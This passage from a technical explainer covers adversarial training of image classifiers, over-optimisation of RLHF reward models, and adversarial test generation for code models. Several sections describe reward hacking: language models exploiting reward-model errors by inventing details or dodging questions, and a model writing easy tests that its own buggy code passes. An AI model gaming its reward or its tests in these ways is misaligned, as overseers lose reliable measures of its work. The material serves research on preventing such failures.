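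| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the first three sets, ordinary accuracy rose slightly while worst-case accuracy fell, so a team that checked only ordinary test images would have missed the decline. The ImageNet figures come from a published network that was trained further, and its results fluctuated a lot towards the end.

Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths, and worst-case accuracy fell after its peak in all of them, so network size doesn't explain the fall. The widest networks had the best peaks, and the final results showed the same double descent as in ordinary training. Making the network smaller would therefore lower the peak without preventing the fall.

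They then compared several remedies on a smaller network. An L1 penalty adds a term to the training loss proportional to the absolute size of each weight, which pushes many weights to zero. Cutout hides a random square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. For early stopping, the researchers set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. The table gives worst-case accuracy with the best setting found for each remedy.

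| Remedy | Final network | Best point during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| L1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| L2 penalty | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra images | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Weak penalties didn't stop the overfitting, and penalties strong enough to stop it limited the network's accuracy. Combining early stopping with a penalty, cutout or mixup was little better than early stopping alone. Combining it with half a million extra photographs, labelled by an ordinary classifier, gave a clear improvement if training stopped at a good moment, though accuracy varied widely even late in training.

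Early stopping also explained much of the field's apparent progress. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called TRADES, with a reported worst-case accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. That result depended on a network saved soon after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues continued the training to the end, accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same type of network and number of attack steps.

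Later work had much more success with extra images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues used 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. A network trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images had a worst-case accuracy of 56.9% and an ordinary accuracy of 77.2%. When nine-tenths of the training images were generated ones, these rose to 73.8% and 94.4%. Neither network was trained with early stopping. As in CoinRun, new training examples helped far more than penalties did.

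### Defences that fit the attack

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because the attack runs the network several times for each image. A one-step attack takes less, but when Mądry and colleagues trained networks against one that could change each image by a large amount, the networks learned to handle that attack and had no resistance to the multi-step PGD attack. Rice and colleagues distinguish this failure from the overfitting in their own experiments, where worst-case accuracy peaks and then falls. Running a stronger attack on the training images can detect a network that has fitted a weak attack, but the fall in accuracy appears only on held-out images.

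Networks trained with a one-step attack can fail suddenly as the allowed changes to the images grow. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a network trained on CIFAR-100 with an improved one-step attack did nearly as well as one trained with a ten-step attack when the allowed changes were small (22.7% correct against 23.8%). With the largest changes tested, the one-step network got 0% right and the ten-step network got 4.1%.

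A defence can also look strong because it disables the attack used to test it. Suppose a classifier first rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 100 and 101 both round to 96, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. Raising the value to 105 changes the rounded value to 112. The harmful changes still exist, and an attacker who tries changes without using the gradient can find them. Rice and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues that defeated many published defences whose gradients were hidden in broadly this way.

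*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a standard test called AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. A network's answer for an image counts as correct only if it is right under all four attacks. Suppose two attacks each cause errors on 40 of 100 images, with 20 images in common. Either attack alone would give the network a score of 60%, but together they cause errors on 60 images, so the score is 40%. Croce and Hein found that some attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one of the four always worked well.

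AutoAttack's settings are the same for every network, so researchers can't make their own defence look better by tuning the attack poorly. When researchers used it to recheck published defences, almost all did worse than their original papers had reported. The original adversarial tests had been too weak or too easy to disable.

AutoAttack is itself a visible test, because anyone designing a defence can run it repeatedly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, partly to discourage researchers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack.

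### The best results and their cost

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and 73.7% under AutoAttack. Training used 300 million generated images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. They estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step require nine times as much computation.

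*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised the network's score to 75.3% without retraining it. The method measures each internal signal's average over the training images and replaces values close to that average with the average itself. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Like pruning, this removes detail from a finished network, on the theory that small variations help an attacker more than the classifier. But the replacement also makes the gradient zero wherever it applies, as rounding does. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack gives some protection against a false gain, but an attack designed for this method would be a better test.

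This modified network was still the most robust on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in Bunzel's 2026 survey, *VanillaBench*. Wu and colleagues report nearly the same score, 75.0%, with higher ordinary accuracy, 95.8%. They used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, and trained it with Lion, the optimiser discovered by evolutionary search. At their reported speed, the training would have taken about 43 hours on a large group of Google's TPU chips. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so this is a lot of computation for a very simple task.

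More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

They also asked why accuracy should level off below 100%. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some showed nothing recognisable, and others looked clearly like a different kind of object. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

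So the original label isn't always right for the altered image, even when no colour value changes by more than 8. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The panel was only three people, all from the team that built the network, so they had a stake in the result. But they were much more accurate on the unaltered versions of the same images, so poor image quality alone can't explain their errors.

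### Changes left out of training

Training against one kind of change does not necessarily protect against another. A common alternative to the limit of 8 per colour value is to rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and limit the total distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids. The distance limit lets an attacker change a single value by 127 on the original scale, far more than 8. But changing all 3,072 values by 8 gives a distance of about 1.7, which exceeds 0.5.

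Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply once changes were slightly larger than those used in training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, write that robust networks still often overfit to one size of change. Their remedy, like varying the friction for a robot hand, was to train a single network on a range of sizes, with the size as an extra input. On three sets of small images, it matched or beat a collection of networks that each specialised in one size, and it worked for sizes not used in training. It needed only 4.6% more parameters.

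Other kinds of change remain harder for these classifiers to handle. An adversarial patch is a small area of an image that the attacker can alter without the usual limit on each pixel. According to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), most of the networks fine-tuned in a 2023 study of such patches were ineffective in tests of generalisation. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines what several networks learn from different tasks, had more success with image corruptions that were absent from training, and consistently did better on them than other forms of adversarial training.

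A test that includes many kinds of artificial change may still miss changes that occur in real use. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests networks on ordinary images, three kinds of limited attack and common corruptions, but acknowledges that these artificial changes differ from real ones.

### The dispute over ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on ordinary images by about 8 points. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy fell further as the training attack got stronger. They argued that this may be unavoidable because the best solution for ordinary accuracy differs from the best one for robustness.

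Suppose one feature of an image indicates the right class 90% of the time, and no small change can affect it. Hundreds of fainter features together indicate the right class 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse all of them. A network trained on ordinary images will rely on the faint features and get 99% right, then fail under attack. A network trained for the worst case has to ignore them, so it gets 90% right with or without an attack. More training data wouldn't let one network get 99% right on ordinary images and 90% right under attack.

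Zhang and colleagues built TRADES around a similar trade-off. They split the worst-case error into the ordinary error and a "boundary" error, which covers images that the network gets right until an attacker changes them. The CIFAR-10 network of 2017 had a worst-case error of 54.2%, made up of 12.7% ordinary error and 41.5% boundary error. TRADES lets engineers choose how much weight to put on robustness, but a higher weight doesn't always help. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight from 3 to 6, ordinary accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.1% and accuracy under attack fell from 71.3% to 70.7%.

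*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) points to a different cause. It proves that, in linear regression without noise, the trade-off disappears if the model also learns from unlabelled data, so the conflict in that setting comes from having too little data. The experiments with generated images support this view, because adding them raised both kinds of accuracy. The best network from Wu and colleagues is slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the ordinary network of 2017.

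But ordinary networks have improved too, and the best now classify 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points in the main CIFAR-10 group, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two did better than their ordinary counterparts, by about 0.4 points each. About half the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. Some of the robust networks had also trained on extra images, so the comparison may understate the accuracy lost by making a network robust. More data has reduced that loss, but there is little evidence so far that it can eliminate it.

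## Language models trained against a learned reward

A request for advice has many possible answers, some better than others, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The answers improve at first, but with more training the scores can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

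### A score learned from comparisons

To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts its weights so that the scores predict people's choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability is 73%. With a lead of three points, it is 95%.

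The reward model's score is only a proxy for quality. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and people sometimes prefer an answer that merely looks right. The language model's answers also change during training, so the reward model has to score kinds of answers that were not in its comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and the language model will learn to write needlessly long ones. In effect, training searches for the reward model's mistakes, as an adversarial attack does with an image classifier.

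### The rise and fall of the true score

Asking people to judge every stage of training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They could then optimise a language model against a proxy and check the gold score at any point.

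They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights instead. For both, they used the KL divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model:

KL = average of ln(new probability of an answer / its starting probability)

The average is over the new model's answers. If the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time and the new model always gives it, the KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n sampling, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

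With d as the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the average gold scores, counted from zero for the starting model:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The numbers a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve below uses the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers per prompt | KL | d | Gold score |
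|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here, and its height is a²/(4b), which is 1. On this curve, picking the answer the proxy scores highest out of 60,000 gives a worse result than picking from 10. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula for that curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

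Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers. It still fitted when they tested it on held-out results for up to 60,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters picked.

| Answers to choose from | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
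| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly scored the pothole above the sponge. But it also makes mistakes, so the experiment measures how far a proxy's scores differ from another model's, and only indirectly how far they differ from human judgments.

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, so keeping the reward model small gave no protection. More data also helped, but only if it was new. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, while using 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

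Normally distributed noise in the proxy would make its scores too high, but couldn't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the proxy, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

The true score doesn't always peak and then fall when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score is inaccurate but still ranks all answers correctly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true score in best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point, which can be either a peak or a low from which the score recovers.

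Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, and used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for answer length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

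### A price on leaving the starting model

The usual remedy in RLHF is a KL penalty, which charges the language model for departing from the starting model:

training reward = proxy score − β × ln(new probability / starting probability)

Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises an answer's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. The natural logarithm of 500 is 6.2, so the model loses 0.62 points each time it gives that answer.

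The KL penalty resembles a description-length cost. If we compress the new model's answers with a code designed for the starting model, the KL is the average number of extra nats we need per answer. The starting model serves as the description language fixed in advance. PAC-Bayes bounds contain a divergence of the same form.

But the penalty measures the answers, while a description length measures the program or network that produces them. Training could change every weight without increasing the penalty if the answers stayed the same. The penalty doesn't favour simple answers either, since it doesn't penalise rambling if the starting model already rambled. Unlike the Occam bound, it also doesn't limit the error rate on new inputs.

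Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty didn't improve the best attainable gold score, because the gold score at any given KL was the same with or without it. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller KL, so it acted like stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm also already limited how much the model could change in each update.

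A KL penalty can still make training easier to control. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares it with a bonus for less predictable answers. The penalty grows as the model drifts from the reference model, which pulls it back. The bonus has no such effect, and training with it over-optimised at a higher learning rate. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, because a penalty can hold the model near a good stopping point without making that point any better.

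### Equally accurate reward models, opposite habits

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on small open models with a KL penalty throughout. They used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of falling, and they attribute this to the penalty. In a single exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties.

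*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) also found that the gold score fell when the penalty was small, whether the researchers had edited the reward model to favour or disfavour headings and lists.

A model's gold score can stay steady while its behaviour changes greatly. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. The two reward models had learned from the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate on held-out ones (79.8%).

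| Language model | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before RLHF) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before RLHF) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

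The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, so language models trained against it made details up. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, and language models trained against it typically explained how to look the answer up. In the last row, the share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%, although the gold score on ordinary prompts had risen. Those prompts rarely included questions of this kind, so the average gold score did not reflect the drop, just as average accuracy did not reflect the losses in pruned image networks.

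### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model in which the true scores of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution.

The best of N such draws is, on average, about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, and selecting it costs about ln N nats of KL. A budget of K nats therefore can't buy a gain of more than √(2K). The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others. If a share p of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together are

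true gain ≤ standard deviation × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Once the budget K exceeds roughly ln(pM), increasing it further can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons M therefore justifies adding only about 0.7 nats to the budget.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the number of comparisons, M, by varying it from 600 to 300,000 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. For their smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the square root of M (80.3%) and M itself (57.1%) were clearly worse. The returns from extra comparisons therefore shrink quickly. Aouad and colleagues simulated the effect of reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers, and left tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

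### Rare answers with enormous scores

The √(2K) limit depends on the normal distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the proxy score has no such limit if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Some language models can then get an arbitrarily high proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL, with no real improvement.

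Suppose the starting model has probability 1/t³ of giving an answer whose proxy score is more than t points too high. A new model gives such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score rises by more than 10 points in every row below.

| Error above | Starting probability | New probability | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^9 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 |
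| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

The KL shrinks because the change in probability enters it only as a logarithm, and the new model gives the affected answers less and less often. In the last row, 99,999 answers in 100,000 are the same as before. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.15 could raise the average error by at most 0.55 points.

The theorem from Kwa and colleagues, like the one from Skalse and colleagues on hackable rewards, proves that bad solutions exist but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely raise both the KL and the proxy score. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. In practice, errors seem not to be independent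 of true quality, and Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests that these reward models didn't have heavy tails, though later ones might. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the score.

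### A steeper charge for rare behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* proposes replacing the KL with the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum over outcomes of the squared change in probability divided by the starting probability. In the three rows above, it is about 100,000, 10 million and 100 million. It grows as the KL shrinks because it penalizes the ratio of the probabilities rather than the ratio's logarithm.

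The paper also changes the penalty to compare how often the system ends up in each situation and what it does there, whereas the usual penalty compares only the choice of action in each situation. For example, a driver who steers very slightly to the left at every moment makes almost normal choices but ends up off the road.

With this penalty, a large enough proxy gain guarantees a gain in the true reward. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the starting policy, and we scale both to a standard deviation of 1. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation √(1 − r²). A policy can raise the average error by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², where χ² is the divergence, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the error can account for at most 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.9 therefore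 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the matching penalty weight as √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

*Correlated Proxies* found that penalties on situations led to higher true reward than penalties on actions in every environment tested. The chi-squared version often beat the KL version and was less sensitive to the choice of weight. However, engineers need to know r, so they must measure the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. A sample of that behaviour is also unlikely to include an enormous error that has a probability of 1 in a billion.

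### Repairing the reward model

Developers can also try to make the reward model harder to exploit. *InfoRM* (2024) applies a simplicity penalty to what the reward model reads. The model first turns each answer into a noisy internal summary and then computes the score from the summary alone. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which develops the method further, gives the training objective as

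maximise: fit to people's choices − β × information kept in the summaries

The fit is the log-probability that the reward model gives to people's actual choices. The information term is a KL divergence between each summary and a fixed distribution, so it is closer to a description length than the penalty on the language model's answers is. Suppose β is 0.1 and recording an answer's tone takes half a nat for each of the two answers in a comparison. The information penalty is then 0.1, so recording tone is worthwhile only if it raises the probability given to the actual choice enough, for instance from 70% to more than 77%. *InfoRM* also uses the summaries to detect over-optimisation during training.

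The method should discard details that do little to predict people's choices, but it should keep length if length predicts them well. In *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a LessWrong discussion of the work by Gao and colleagues, one participant suggested simplifying the reward model as a general answer to Goodhart's law. Another replied that this fails when the simplest rule that fits the data is a bad one. The 2024 study of direct training found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which supports the second view.

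*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) instead looks for answers that a reward model overrates and adds them to its training data. A slightly altered image can keep its original label, but developers need another way to tell that an answer is bad. The method, Adv-RM, compares scores from several reward models. If one scores an answer highly and the others don't, the high score is probably a mistake. The paper reports that the added examples made RLHF significantly more stable and effective, though the method used about three times as much computation as standard RLHF.

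Adv-RM can miss a bad answer that every reward model in the group overrates. This could happen with the two reward models in Wang and colleagues' experiments. When a user suggested a wrong answer, each model gave about the same score whether or not the language model agreed, so comparing their scores would not have exposed the mistake.

New human comparisons can correct errors that all the reward models share, if people notice them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during RLHF. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. With b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would add about 1.9 points. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for very large k because the gain would grow without limit. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues in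 which repeated rounds reduced over-optimisation, but by less each time.

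## Code models trained against models that write tests

Developers don't need a learned reward model to train a language model to write code, because they can run each program and check what it returns. They usually use unit tests, each of which calls a function with a particular input and compares the result with the right answer. The model writes several programs for the same problem, and each program's reward is the fraction of tests it passes. Training then makes the programs with above-average rewards more likely.

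A program can earn full reward despite a bug if the tests never trigger it. Suppose a model writes four programs for a problem with four tests. Program A is correct, B has a bug that the tests miss, and C and D pass two tests each. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.

| Program | Reward, four tests | Push from training | Reward with a fifth test that only A passes | Push from training |
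|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.35 |
| B (hidden bug) | 1 | +1 | 0.8 | +0.58 |
| C and D | 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.96 |

With four tests, training reinforces the bug as strongly as the correct program. With the fifth test, training reinforces B less strongly but doesn't discourage it, because B still does better than C and D.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even carefully built benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per problem. A bug that affects 10% of inputs has a 59% chance of going undetected by five random tests.

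### Wrong programs with perfect scores

In 2022 the DeepMind team behind AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, found that 30% to 60% of programs that passed every test in existing datasets were wrong, depending on the dataset. In the team's own dataset, extra tests made by altering existing inputs cut the figure to 4%.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found the same weakness in HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems. Its tool, EvalPlus, generates new test inputs with a language model and by altering existing inputs. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that EvalPlus multiplied the number of HumanEval tests by 81. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) reports that the new tests lowered the pass rates of 14 language models by up to 15%.

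Most of the new tests were redundant. A reduced set, 47 times smaller than the full expansion and less than twice the size of the original HumanEval, was about as good at catching wrong programs. A few well-chosen tests can therefore catch most of the wrong programs that a much larger set catches, which is a reason to train a model to choose them.

### A training step in Code-A1

Wang and colleagues train two language models together, one to write code and one to write tests that the code fails. Both start as copies of the same Qwen model, and the tester first gets some ordinary training in the format of a test. For each problem, a training step goes like this:

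1. The coder writes eight programs.
2. The tester reads the problem and one of the programs, then writes eight sets of five tests aimed at that program. It does the same for the other seven.
3. A computer runs each test input through a reference solution, a program that the researchers treat as correct. It discards inputs that crash the reference solution and repeated inputs. If the tester predicted the wrong answer, the computer substitutes the reference solution's answer and keeps the test.
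4. The computer runs each program on the new tests written for it and on stored tests that earlier programs failed.
5. The coder earns more for passing tests, and the tester earns more when the coder fails them.
6. Newly failed tests go into the store, called the Mistake Book. Each stored test has a count that rises when a program fails it and falls when a program passes it. The test leaves the store when its count reaches zero.

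The coder's reward gives equal weight to old and new tests:

coder's reward = (share of stored tests passed + average share of new tests passed) / 2

The tester's reward for a set of tests has two parts:

tester's reward = α × share of tests that are valid + (1 − α) × difficulty

difficulty = (share of stored tests passed − share of new tests passed + 1) / 2

A test counts as valid here only if the tester predicted the right answer. If the store has no tests for a problem yet, the coder's reward is the share of new tests passed, and the difficulty is 1 minus that share.

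Suppose a program passes 60% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones. The coder's reward is 0.5, and the difficulty is 0.6. If four of the five new tests are valid and α is 0.5, the tester's reward is 0.7.

Difficulty is highest when the program fails every new test, as it was for Hillis's parasites, so the contest could end in disengagement. The validity part makes this less likely, because the tester usually can't work out the answers for very hard inputs. When Wang and colleagues removed the validity part (α = 0), training became unstable. They scored the tester by multiplying the accuracy of its tests by the share of deliberately broken programs that the tests caught. The score was 3.9% with α = 0 and 7.1% with α = 0.5. With α = 1, the tester wrote trivial tests.

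One example is threeSum, the problem of finding every different set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The coder's program sorted the list, fixed one number, and searched for the other two by moving inwards from both ends of the remaining numbers. It passed all eight tests in the dataset and all the tests the tester wrote before training.

After training, the tester tried the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0. The program fixed −2 and matched it first with the two outer 1s, then with the two inner 1s. It therefore returned −2, 1, 1 twice, although the problem forbids duplicates. A list with only three 1s wouldn't have exposed the bug, because only one number would have been left after the first match. Random lists seldom contain that much repetition, but a tester that can read the program can detect that it skips repeated values only for the number it fixes.

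### Small gains over fixed tests

Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with ordinary training on the dataset's fixed tests. The table gives the average share of correct programs on three benchmarks: HumanEval+ (the version expanded by EvalPlus), MBPP+ and BigCodeBench.

| Model size | Before training | Fixed tests | Code-A1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.21% | 56.23% | 56.95% | 0.72 |
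| 3 billion | 60.84% | 65.14% | 66.15% | 1.01 |
| 7 billion | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.72% | 0.35 |

Code-A1 did better at all three model sizes, but the margins are small and Wang and colleagues give no error bars. The smallest model's largest lead was 1.5 points on HumanEval+, or two or three of its 164 problems. Fixed tests alone produced 5.0 of the 5.7 points that model gained from training. Wang and colleagues call the fixed tests human-annotated, but they come from KodCode, a dataset described as synthetic in the title of the paper that introduced it. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about tests that people write with care.

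They also trained the smallest model with parts of the method missing or changed.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter coder | Average on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 56.95% |
| Fixed tests written by the trained tester | 56.75% |
| Tester doesn't predict answers | 56.59% |
| Fixed tests from the dataset | 56.23% |
| No stored failures | 55.78% |
| Tester can't see the code | 55.00% |

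Without either the stored failures or access to the code, the contest did worse than training on the dataset's fixed tests. Wang and colleagues think the stored failures keep the coder from reintroducing bugs it has already fixed. An archive of old opponents serves the same purpose in evolutionary contests that cycle.

The second row suggests that most of the small advantage came from having better tests rather than from changing them as the coder improved. A new coder trained on a fixed set of tests from the finished tester did nearly as well as the one trained against the tester throughout. If that result holds up, a team could train the two models together once and reuse the tests.

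Every new test still needs a reference solution. After training, even the largest tester reached only 37% accuracy on a separate test-writing benchmark, so without the reference solution many of its tests would reward wrong code or penalise correct code. Wang and colleagues suggest that agreement among several programs might replace the reference solution. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) describes ConVerTest, a system that already relies on such agreement. But if most of the programs share a bug, as they easily could on threeSum, their agreement would confirm the wrong answer.

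### When the solver writes its own tests

A single model could write both the code and the tests, but it might then choose tests that its own faulty code passes. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it could write one that returns the list unchanged and test it only on lists already in order. The tests would be valid, and the function would pass them all.

The reward formulas show where the temptation comes from. Suppose one model collected both of Code-A1's rewards before any failures were stored. If its program passes a share p of the tests, a share v of the tests are valid, and α is 0.5, the total is

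p + 0.5 × v + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5 × p + 0.5 × v

When one model writes both the program and the tests, its total reward rises with p, so it does best by writing valid tests that its own program passes. When the coder and tester are separate models, the tester gets no share of the coder's reward.

Wang and colleagues argue that a single model would collude if it could see its own code while writing tests, but they didn't train one that could. The incentive may also be weaker than the sum would imply, because GRPO compares each set of tests only with other sets for the same program. Their single-model version, called self-play, was given only the problem when writing tests. It averaged 55.88%, 64.67% and 70.39%, slightly below Code-A1 at all three sizes.

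Using two models doesn't seem to help by itself. When the separate tester couldn't see the code, the smallest coder scored 55.00%, lower than with self-play. Separating the models helps by letting developers show the tester the code without inviting collusion.

### Where other systems get right answers

Similar systems differ mainly in what the tester sees and what they use as an oracle. An earlier test writer, from *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), learned from the outputs of reference code because language models often predict wrong answers. Code-A1 and three other newer systems also depend on some kind of reference.

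| System | Does the tester see the code? | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | Yes | Reference solution |
| ATGen | Yes | Reference solution, plus human-written tests to confirm that a program is faulty |
| UTRL | No | Reference solution |
| CURE | No | Existing unit tests |

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the tester. When the tester catches a faulty program, another language model writes more programs until one passes the tester's latest test but fails the human-written tests, or until it runs out of attempts. If one does, it becomes the tester's next target. The researchers tried different rewards for the tester before adding this adversarial step.

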